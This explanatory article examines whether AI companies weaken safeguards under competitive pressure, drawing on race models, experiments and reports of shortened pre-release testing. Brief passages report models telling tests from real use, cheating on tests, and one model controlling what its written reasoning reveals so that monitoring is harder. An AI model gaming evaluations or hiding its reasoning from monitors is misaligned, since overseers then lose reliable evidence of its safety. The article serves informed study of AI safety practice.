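# Do AI companies release models with weakened safeguards to win publicity and beat competitors?

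## What are an AI model's safeguards, and what counts as weakening them?

An AI company's safeguards are its measures to stop a model from causing harm: training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who may use it, and testing it before release. All of them have drawbacks for the company. Testing takes weeks in which a competitor may launch first, filters use computing power, and a cautious model turns away customers who meant no harm. Critics of the industry therefore accuse companies of releasing models before the safeguards are ready in order to beat a rival, and of keeping safeguards loose on purpose because a model with few restrictions attracts attention.

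Most of the disputes concern frontier models, meaning those among the most capable when released, and they often involve the same five American companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes Claude. Google develops the Gemini models through its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

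### From training data to public release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages: collecting and cleaning data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, release, and monitoring afterwards. In practice the stages overlap, and developers can add safeguards at nearly all of them.

The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data. A developer can remove documents on weapons or methods of attack, using keyword searches or programs that recognise such material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the industry's own association, gives two reasons why filtering is not enough by itself. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful, since the biology behind a vaccine may help someone alter a pathogen. A model can also develop a harmful ability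 by combining information from documents that are each harmless. After any filtering, the developer pre-trains the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which produces a base model with broad knowledge.

How the model responds to a request depends mostly on post-training, which includes refusal training. Developers show the model example requests paired with the refusals they want, then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers and penalise bad ones. They also attack the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its training, and train it to resist them. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get past it by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps.

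A model's refusals depend partly on its system prompt, the written instructions a company puts ahead of every conversation. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt included a refusal policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar improvement from the safety instructions on the company's own website. A company can therefore weaken a model's safeguards in an afternoon by editing a paragraph, with no retraining and little outward sign.

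Companies add misuse filters when they turn a model into a product. A misuse filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, and its filters block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Anthropic accepts that Fable's filters will block some harmless requests in exchange for a wider margin of safety. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the filters on the earlier Fable 5 "quite sensitive" and frustrating for users, but it also quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions never trigger them.

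Access limits such as vetting vary greatly in strictness. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations first, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. A company that releases a model's weights openly gives up access limits altogether. It cannot recall the model, and users can remove the other safeguards more easily.

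Companies test models before releasing them. To measure how much a model could help a determined wrongdoer, Anthropic can test a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. To test the safeguards themselves, companies and outside specialists attack a version that has them. That version may not be the finished one; xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). A company's safety framework, its written rules on which safeguards a model of a given ability needs, then sets out how it should respond to the results. Bad results can stop a launch, as when OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). Passing the tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because models can increasingly tell a test from real use.

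When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card doesn't block anything itself, but it gives outsiders something to compare the next model with. Its weakness is that the company writes it, and Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself. Cards do still include unfavorable results. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had.

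A safeguard can become less effective without anyone deciding to weaken it. One example is monitoring, which continues after a model's launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes automatic checks for misbehaviour that use significant computing power and run whenever outside customers have the model use software tools. It also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because Astra has more control over what its written reasoning reveals.

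Each of these measures sometimes fails, so companies combine several, which security engineers call defence in depth. This makes it harder to judge accusations that a company has weakened its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model with better-trained behaviour might need fewer access restrictions. A company that removes one safeguard and strengthens another may not have weakened its protections overall, and a critic who looks only at the missing safeguard will misjudge the change.

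### Four ways to weaken a safeguard

A company can leave a safeguard out, loosen a rule, shorten the testing or change the written standard. Some of these changes are much easier for an outsider to notice than others.

| Way of weakening | Invented example | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a safeguard out | A company launches a model without its usual filter for questions about explosives, because the filter slows replies. | Anyone who tries such questions |
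| Loosen a rule | An image generator that used to refuse pictures of real politicians starts to draw them. | Any user who repeats an old request |
| Shorten the testing | Outside testers who expected four weeks get five days, because a rival launches on Monday. | Only staff and testers, until one of them talks |
| Change the written standard | "No release without an outside audit" becomes "we aim for an outside audit", a week before an unaudited release. | Anyone who kept the old text |

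Shortened testing is the hardest to see from outside. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers say they now get far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, attributed the problem to companies granting access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." That also gives testers a reason not to complain by name.

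Changes to companies' written standards are public, and so are outsiders' objections. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to reverse what it calls a "walk-back" on commitments to pause.

A company may also loosen a rule openly. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 had blocked, and Anthropic announced the change in the system card. The release kept filters that err towards blocking too much. Nobody can tell from the change alone whether Anthropic was giving in to customers or correcting a rule that had been too strict.

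### Speed and publicity as motives

A company in a hurry does not want to wait for strong safeguards, even if it has nothing against them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists "race dynamics" among the factors that make every AI risk worse. In such a race, each company's speed, or the speed its rivals expect of it, pushes the others to release models before they have tested them enough. Inside a company, this becomes launch pressure, where managers set the release date around a rival, an event or a business target rather than around test results. Launch pressure most affects work that takes time, first testing and then any filters the engineers have not finished.

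The publicity motive instead affects the rules about what a model will draw, write or discuss. Loose rules are part of the product's appeal, because people share what the model did for them and each refusal by a competitor's model becomes free advertising. A company may loosen these rules without a deadline, and another month of testing wouldn't change its decision. A company that was only short of time would install a finished filter if it were given one, but a company that wanted notoriety would leave it switched off.

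A company may loosen a model's safeguards both to win publicity and to beat competitors, but it can also have other commercial reasons. Models sometimes decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. This annoys ordinary customers, and a company may relax a rule for that reason alone.

### Three tests for an accusation

To support either charge, a case has to give the answer yes to three questions:

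1. Was the safeguard weaker than before, or weaker than the company's own standard required?
2. Did launch pressure or the wish for attention cause this?
3. Would the safeguard have stayed stronger otherwise?

A company weakens its safeguards when they fall below its own past safeguards or its promises. Every company would fall short of an ideal standard, so a company's failure to meet one would not be evidence of its motives. Comparisons with past safeguards need care when models become more capable, because the same safeguards may not be enough for a more dangerous model. For example, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Whether they were enough depended on the new model's abilities, which Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, to be below its threshold for help with novel weapons.

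Safeguards can weaken for many innocent reasons. Engineers make mistakes, computing power runs short, and managers sometimes sincerely conclude that a rule does more harm than good. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a deadline or a publicity plan was the cause.

Competitive pressure at the time a company weakened a safeguard doesn't show that the safeguard would have stayed stronger without it. Suppose executives mention a rival's launch in the meeting where they cut a test from four weeks to one. If they had already planned the cut because a year of results had taught them nothing, the launch made no difference. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the launch. The closest available evidence is a dated plan that the company abandoned, or how it treated a similar model when no competitor was close.

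### What each kind of evidence can prove

Anyone with access to an old and a new model can often measure whether safeguards were weakened by giving both the same requests and counting the refusals. A company's motive can't be measured this way, and the kind of evidence for it matters a great deal. Internal documents are the strongest evidence, followed roughly by sworn testimony, accounts from named staff, accounts from anonymous staff, and timing alone.

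Internal documents deserve the most weight because the people involved wrote them at the time, usually with no outside audience in mind. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, draws partly on messages in which two employees warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models came out on time. This exchange is very direct evidence of launch pressure. The article's claim that OpenAI then added no security measures deserves less weight because it comes from unnamed workers.

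In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former technology chief, Mira Murati, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered no, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Murati faced a penalty for lying under oath, but her testimony depends on memory, and she now runs a competing company. Her testimony is also about what Altman said, and doesn't establish whether the board eventually reviewed the model.

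Staff who speak under their own names risk their reputations, and others can check where they worked and what they could have seen. They may also have personal motives. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit in which a former engineer says xAI dismissed him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok. He was in a position to know, but he also stands to gain if the court agrees with him.

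When staff are anonymous, readers cannot make those checks and have to trust that the reporter did. Having many sources helps somewhat. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen, too many for a single grudge to explain. But they describe a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it, and even a widespread fear of that sort does not show which safeguard, if any, somebody weakened.

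Release timing is the easiest evidence to find, but also the weakest. Anthropic dated its system card for Fable 5.1 to September 1, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Those dates are equally consistent with Anthropic hurrying to be first, OpenAI hurrying to respond, or both companies finishing on schedule.

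## Why might competition lead a company to cut safety work?

Companies have a commercial reason to hurry, though launches in the same week are weak evidence of their motives. Testing protects a company against an accident that will probably not happen, while it can lose customers straight away by launching late. A small example shows when these incentives make skipping the tests worthwhile for a company.

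### When skipping tests pays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both test their models fully, each has a 50% chance of winning the market and a 2% chance of an accident that costs the company an amount L. If only one company skips the tests, its accident risk rises to 10%, but it launches sooner, so its chance of winning rises to 80% and its rival's falls to 20%. If both skip the tests, neither gains a head start, so each has a 50% chance of winning and a 10% accident risk.

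A company's expected profit is its chance of winning times 100, minus its accident risk times L:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 50 − 0.02L | 20 − 0.02L |
| Company skips | 80 − 0.10L | 50 − 0.10L |

Skipping safety work adds 30 to the company's expected winnings and 0.08L to its expected accident costs, whatever the rival does. The company therefore gains on average from skipping it when L is below 375.

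When L = 200, each company can expect 46 if both test and 30 if both skip testing. If only one tests, it can expect 16 and its rival 60. Each company does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip, even though both would be better off if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When L = 500, each company does better by testing. It can expect 40 instead of 30 if its rival tests, and 10 instead of 0 if its rival skips. Both companies therefore test without needing an agreement.

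The threshold of 375 is the extra winnings from skipping (30) divided by the extra accident risk (0.08), so it is very sensitive to both numbers. If an early launch raised the chance of winning only to 55%, the threshold would fall to 62.5, and even a fairly small accident loss would justify testing. Optimism about the model raises the threshold managers use. If they believe that skipping adds two percentage points of risk when it adds eight, they will skip for any L below 1,500.

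L also includes only the damage that the company itself pays for. If an accident does 1,000 in damage and the company pays 200 of it, L is 200, and the company still skips the safety work.

### What makes an accident expensive for the company

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, warn that competition between AI developers can turn into a "race to the bottom" on safety. This doesn't happen in every industry. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they behave much better than they would if competition alone were enough to ruin safety. The researchers' most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the loss of customers have made companies in older industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

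In the example, these forces raise L. A company that expects an accident to cost 200 skips the tests. If it also expects to lose another 200 from lawsuits and lost business, L is 400 and it runs the tests, even though its rival is as close as before. Regulation can also directly forbid companies to launch untested products.

Askell and colleagues think all these forces are weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a model's safety, so they can't easily pay more for a safer one. Companies and regulators also have trouble measuring the risk, which allows the kind of optimism described above. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Some of it, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, is so diffuse that a court couldn't easily assign it to one company.

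A company also cannot pay more than it is worth. If the company in the example is worth 300, L cannot exceed 300 however terrible the accident, and skipping safety work is always more profitable. Liability is therefore least reliable as a deterrent for the largest accidents. A later section covers how large the penalties for AI companies are in practice.

The argument depends on the first company to launch having an advantage, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge is a weak point. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer, and some business scholars think that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. For this reason, Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they do not believe this.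 Staff and owners usually care to some degree about not hurting people, which pushes companies towards more testing.

Companies can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma by cooperating. Askell and colleagues expect this to be easier when companies trust each other, when they gain a lot from all being careful and lose a lot from all being careless, and when a company that cheats gains little and its victim loses little. Trust would be difficult in the example, because a company that cheats gains 30 in expected winnings and its victim loses 30, out of a market of 100.

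### The race to build the first powerful AI

Real companies can cut safety work a little or a lot, and some are better at building AI than others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, includes both features in its model of a single race to build the first very powerful AI.

In the model, n teams compete to build an AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The smaller μ is, the less capability decides the race and the more a team can gain by skimping on precautions.

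Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows any capability, even its own:

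1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning, instead of letting an equally careful rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. Gain and cost balance when s = μ/(ne).

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety, and a greater role for skill means more.

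When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate, while strong teams can be careful. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its margin over the second-place team. The leader can add precautions until the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake. At full enmity, a leader with a margin of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster.

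| What teams know | Winner's safety level (never above 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ / (ne) | 1 − μ / (ne); zero if μ ≥ ne |
| Only their own, x | x / (ne − e + 1) | 1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(ne − e + 1)) if μ < ne − e + 1; otherwise (ne − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| All capabilities | Δ / e | 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

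With μ = 2, these formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The most capable team wins in all of these cases. The teams cut precautions to improve their positions, but they finish in the same order as they would have if no team had cut any.

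Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 50% when no team knows any team's capability, 67% when every team knows all of them, and 78% when each team knows only its own.

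This result doesn't show that AI companies should keep their progress secret, because the teams in the model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards, whereas companies release models every few months and watch what their rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

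Secrecy makes restraint harder here because a firm that can hide its progress for some time can break an unspoken agreement to hold back and build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness helps because each firm can see that the other is still keeping the agreement.

When the danger is low, the firms race. As in the example with a small L, a risk that is modest, or that managers believe to be modest, is not enough to slow them down. When the danger is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm has too much to lose. In between, either racing or restraint can last, so two firms in identical circumstances may race because each expects the other to.

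### Why one company's restraint achieves little

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI companies. In Gan's model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and finishing the takeoff period earlier improves a company's odds. A company that finishes one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three tie.

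When the companies race, they spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. When they follow a shared rule that maximises their joint value, they finish in 69 months and the risk is 6%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that companies would choose to race at that speed. The model's own contribution is the comparison with the common rule, which is drastic because it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If the rule is allowed to extend the period by at most a year, the period lasts 30 months and the risk is 47%.

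The companies race because each counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds, and because each wants to take the prize from the others. Gan measures the combined strength of these motives by calculating how much another month of delay would have to reduce the total danger before a company accepted it. For a racing company, the required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier and π the prize's share of everything at stake. This comes to about 8.3%. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that, ignoring the danger to others for 0.5, and ordinary impatience for 0.25. Under the common rule, only the impatience remains, so a month of delay is worth accepting if it cuts the danger by 0.25%.

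The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk is less clear. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule disappears. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two is 65%, and it drops to 44% if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest matters a good deal in all versions, but the abstract's figure of over 90% depends on assuming the higher catastrophe risk and removing the contest first.

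Now suppose one company adopts the slow pace alone. Its two rivals slow down only somewhat, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. The rivals are still creating danger and competing with each other. Under Gan's formula, the careful company's chance of the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, to slow the race.

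None of this explains a missing filter or a shortened test very well, because the main model fixes safety effort at 5% of computing power and lets companies choose only how fast to go. If they could set their own safety effort, they would raise it, because serving customers earns them nothing in this model and they could move that computing power to safety without losing anything. In a variation closer to the question, Gan requires every company to devote 25% to safety. Racing companies then raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety effort under a common rule. A company with stronger safeguards may therefore give up part of the added protection by going faster.

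### How people played a simulated race

The models assume players who calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put real people in a similar position by pairing online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

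Unsafe moves also increased the risk that the winner would lose everything earned in the game. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Fewer Unsafe moves lowered it proportionally.

In their two main predictions, registered before collecting the data, the researchers expected that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general taste for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. In the main analysis of 338 participants from the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels. They chose it 64% of the time in the 10% version, which the researchers added later. That difference was significant in a direct comparison but not in the regressions.

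The rules may explain part of this, because they made a small lead very tempting in every version. A player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against someone who never did, won by half a step. Even in the 90% version, that one choice carried only a 10% risk of losing the winnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high when the opponent had just chosen it. This link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in a different type of regression, which they had planned in advance to study risk preferences.

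The evidence about falling behind is less firm than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just played Safe, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Leaving out the players' opening moves made it non-significant (p = 0.113), and in a simpler regression the association was slightly negative. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

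Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe without a comparison group that had no rivals. The players' situation also differed greatly from a company's. Each player decided alone in a couple of minutes, for a few pounds, and an accident hurt nobody else. A company has engineers who may object, lawyers, customers who remember the last failure, and often several rivals whose progress it can only guess. Some of these differences would make a company more careful than a player and others less careful, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

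### Faster and worse work in structural biology

Structural biology provides better evidence that competition lowers quality, because researchers can measure both. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Credit goes mainly to the team that publishes first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the known features of each protein to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

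Teams working on the promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be racing another team. They finished more than two months sooner, and their structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

Hill and Stein checked in several ways whether promising proteins were simply harder to solve. Adjusting for the complexity of the structures barely changed the result. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to map many kinds of protein, and which cared much less about publishing first. The same proteins should have been just as hard for these groups, but the quality of their structures fell off less as the importance of the protein rose. In a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, Hill and Stein also varied at random how much competition respondents believed they faced. Those who believed that a project was very competitive reported that they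 would work faster and carry out fewer quality checks. Because of the random assignment, this is the most direct evidence that competition itself was the cause.

The loser of a race can still get most of the reward. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. *Race to the bottom*, a brief by the same two economists for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that scientists perceive a large gap in credit between first and second place. Some journals have tried to narrow that gap by promising to consider papers from teams that have just lost a race. In the example with two companies, the equivalent would be to reduce the 30 that a company gains by skipping its tests.

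A dangerous AI model may harm people before the company repairs it, which limits the comparison with protein structures. Later teams recovered most of the quality lost in those structures by repeating the work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Price cuts and same-day launches

Many specialists believe that AI companies are under the same kind of pressure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks. Competition that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems was among the five most severe, with an average score of 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated that, if organisations carried on as before, there was a 16.6% chance of it causing a catastrophe (more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five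 years. These figures are opinions about the future and are not based on a count of past accidents.

AI companies face commercial pressure from their competitors. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22, 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 performs as well as the more expensive Fable 5.1 and costs around 40% less to run than Opus 5, which was only two months old. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, everyday versions of GPT-6 Astra, cost outside developers half the promotional price of its previous generation. Both companies had called for a slower pace at the frontier earlier that month, although neither release was a major step up in ability. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-payments company Ramp, told Fortune that the two were in a price war that was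 reducing their ability to profit from AI.

A price war can encourage or discourage safety work. It lowers the reward for rushing by making the market less valuable. If the market in the example were worth 60 instead of 100, skipping would be profitable only if L were below 225. But lower prices also leave less money for testing and filters. And if business customers switch easily to whichever model is newest and cheapest, an early launch wins more of them, which raises the threshold.

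By its own account, Anthropic did not drop safeguards to cut the price of Opus 5.5. It said the model had gone through the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it. The cheaper model also launched with the same tier of safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and AI development that Anthropic had previously reserved for Fable 5.1.

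## Have companies cut safety testing short to meet launch dates?

Nearly all the detailed accounts of hurried testing concern OpenAI. This may be partly because its staff talk readily to reporters, and it doesn't show that other companies take longer. In each account, the alleged cause is pressure to launch, not a wish for publicity. Showing that OpenAI cut testing short to meet a launch date also requires evidence that the testing fell below the company's past practice or its own standard, and that it would have been more thorough without the deadline.

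### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT that could hold spoken conversations, on May 13, 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that the schedule had been tight but a week had been enough to complete them, and that OpenAI was rethinking how it ran such tests. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

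The evidence of launch pressure is fairly good. The party invitation is a small detail, but managers don't usually send one if they think test results might stop the launch. GPT-4o launched one day before Google's annual developer conference. Families suing OpenAI over the model have since cited the conference as a reason for the hurry, though the date alone doesn't prove that.

It is less clear that the testing was weaker than it should have been. The process was new, so OpenAI had no earlier run to compare it with, and both sides say the team finished the tests. Even the staff who complained had expected the model to pass, but they objected that the company had set the launch date before looking at the results. The remark about rethinking the process suggests that the team would have taken longer if it could have, but nobody has shown that a longer test would have found anything.

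Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making AI systems act as people intend, resigned in the week of the launch. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint that safety had lost out to products in recent years. Leike was senior and spoke under his own name, but his complaint was about several years of priorities, so it is consistent with the Post's account but doesn't confirm it.

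### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models, including o3, a reasoning model it launched later that month. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, according to *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, City AM's summary of the report. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought the company should be growing more cautious. Some researchers also said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and pointed to its automated tests and its testing of near-final versions of its models.

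If the figures are right, OpenAI gave testers far less time than before. The comparison with GPT-4 also helps in judging whether competition was the cause, because it nearly compares the same company with and without pressure from rivals. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT set off the present race, and didn't release it until the following March.

However, other changes may also have shortened testing. OpenAI spent part of GPT-4's six months training the model to behave better, and many of the tests were new. By 2025 the company had three years of experience and a good deal of software for running tests. The testers blamed competition, but the report did not include a manager's message ordering a shorter test or an abandoned plan for a longer one. The evidence for launch pressure is therefore what the testers inferred from their position.

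### Does a shorter test have to be a worse one?

Some tests can be run faster without becoming less thorough. In an automated test, software sends a model thousands of fixed questions and grades the answers. With enough chips, a company can finish in hours work that once took its staff weeks, and it can repeat the test on every new version.

Human testing for unexpected flaws is harder to speed up. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance per day of finding a particular flaw. Five testers working for 20 days would have a 63% chance of finding it. If the company cuts the test to five days, their chance falls to 22%. Hiring 15 more testers would bring it back to 63%, but only if working in a larger team doesn't make each tester less effective.

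Testers often can't find a model's dangerous abilities in a short time, because one discovery leads to the next. A tester who finds half of a jailbreak on Monday may need the rest of the week to complete it. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

Engineers also need time before launch to fix the problems that testing finds. If a five-day test just before launch reveals a flaw on the fourth day, and the flaw takes ten days to fix, the company has to delay the launch or release the model with the flaw.

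OpenAI's point about near-final versions has some merit. A company that starts testing before it finishes training may have done months of work by the time it has a final version, so counting only the last few days would underestimate its testing. But early results are useful only if they still apply to the finished model. A model's knowledge of biology probably changes little in the last weeks of training, while its readiness to refuse can change a lot. The company can check by repeating the automated tests on the final version and bringing back the human testers if the scores have changed. To judge whether OpenAI tested o3 enough, an outsider would need to know which versions it tested, for how long, and how they differed from the one it released.

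Automation also works best on older tests, which companies can run quickly but now learn little from. Axios reports that frontier models score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that it is hard to tell how capable they are. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models also cheat more in tests.

Better tests are expensive. One AI company asked EquiStamp, a testing firm, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models have to find serious flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testing may therefore have become less adequate even at companies that have not shortened it.

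### What outside testers can do in a few days

Outside testers have less control over their time than a company's own staff. Axios describes testers who now get days instead of weeks, and researchers who have to share a single connection to the model with other groups. Those researchers soon reach the connection's limit on requests, so they can't run large tests before the launch and may get much less than five days of work done in five days of access.

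Outside testers' late place in the schedule probably makes this worse. If they receive a model only when it is nearly finished, and training overruns by a week while the launch date stays fixed, they have a week less to test it. The company may have completed all its own tests and still have left them too little time to check its conclusions.

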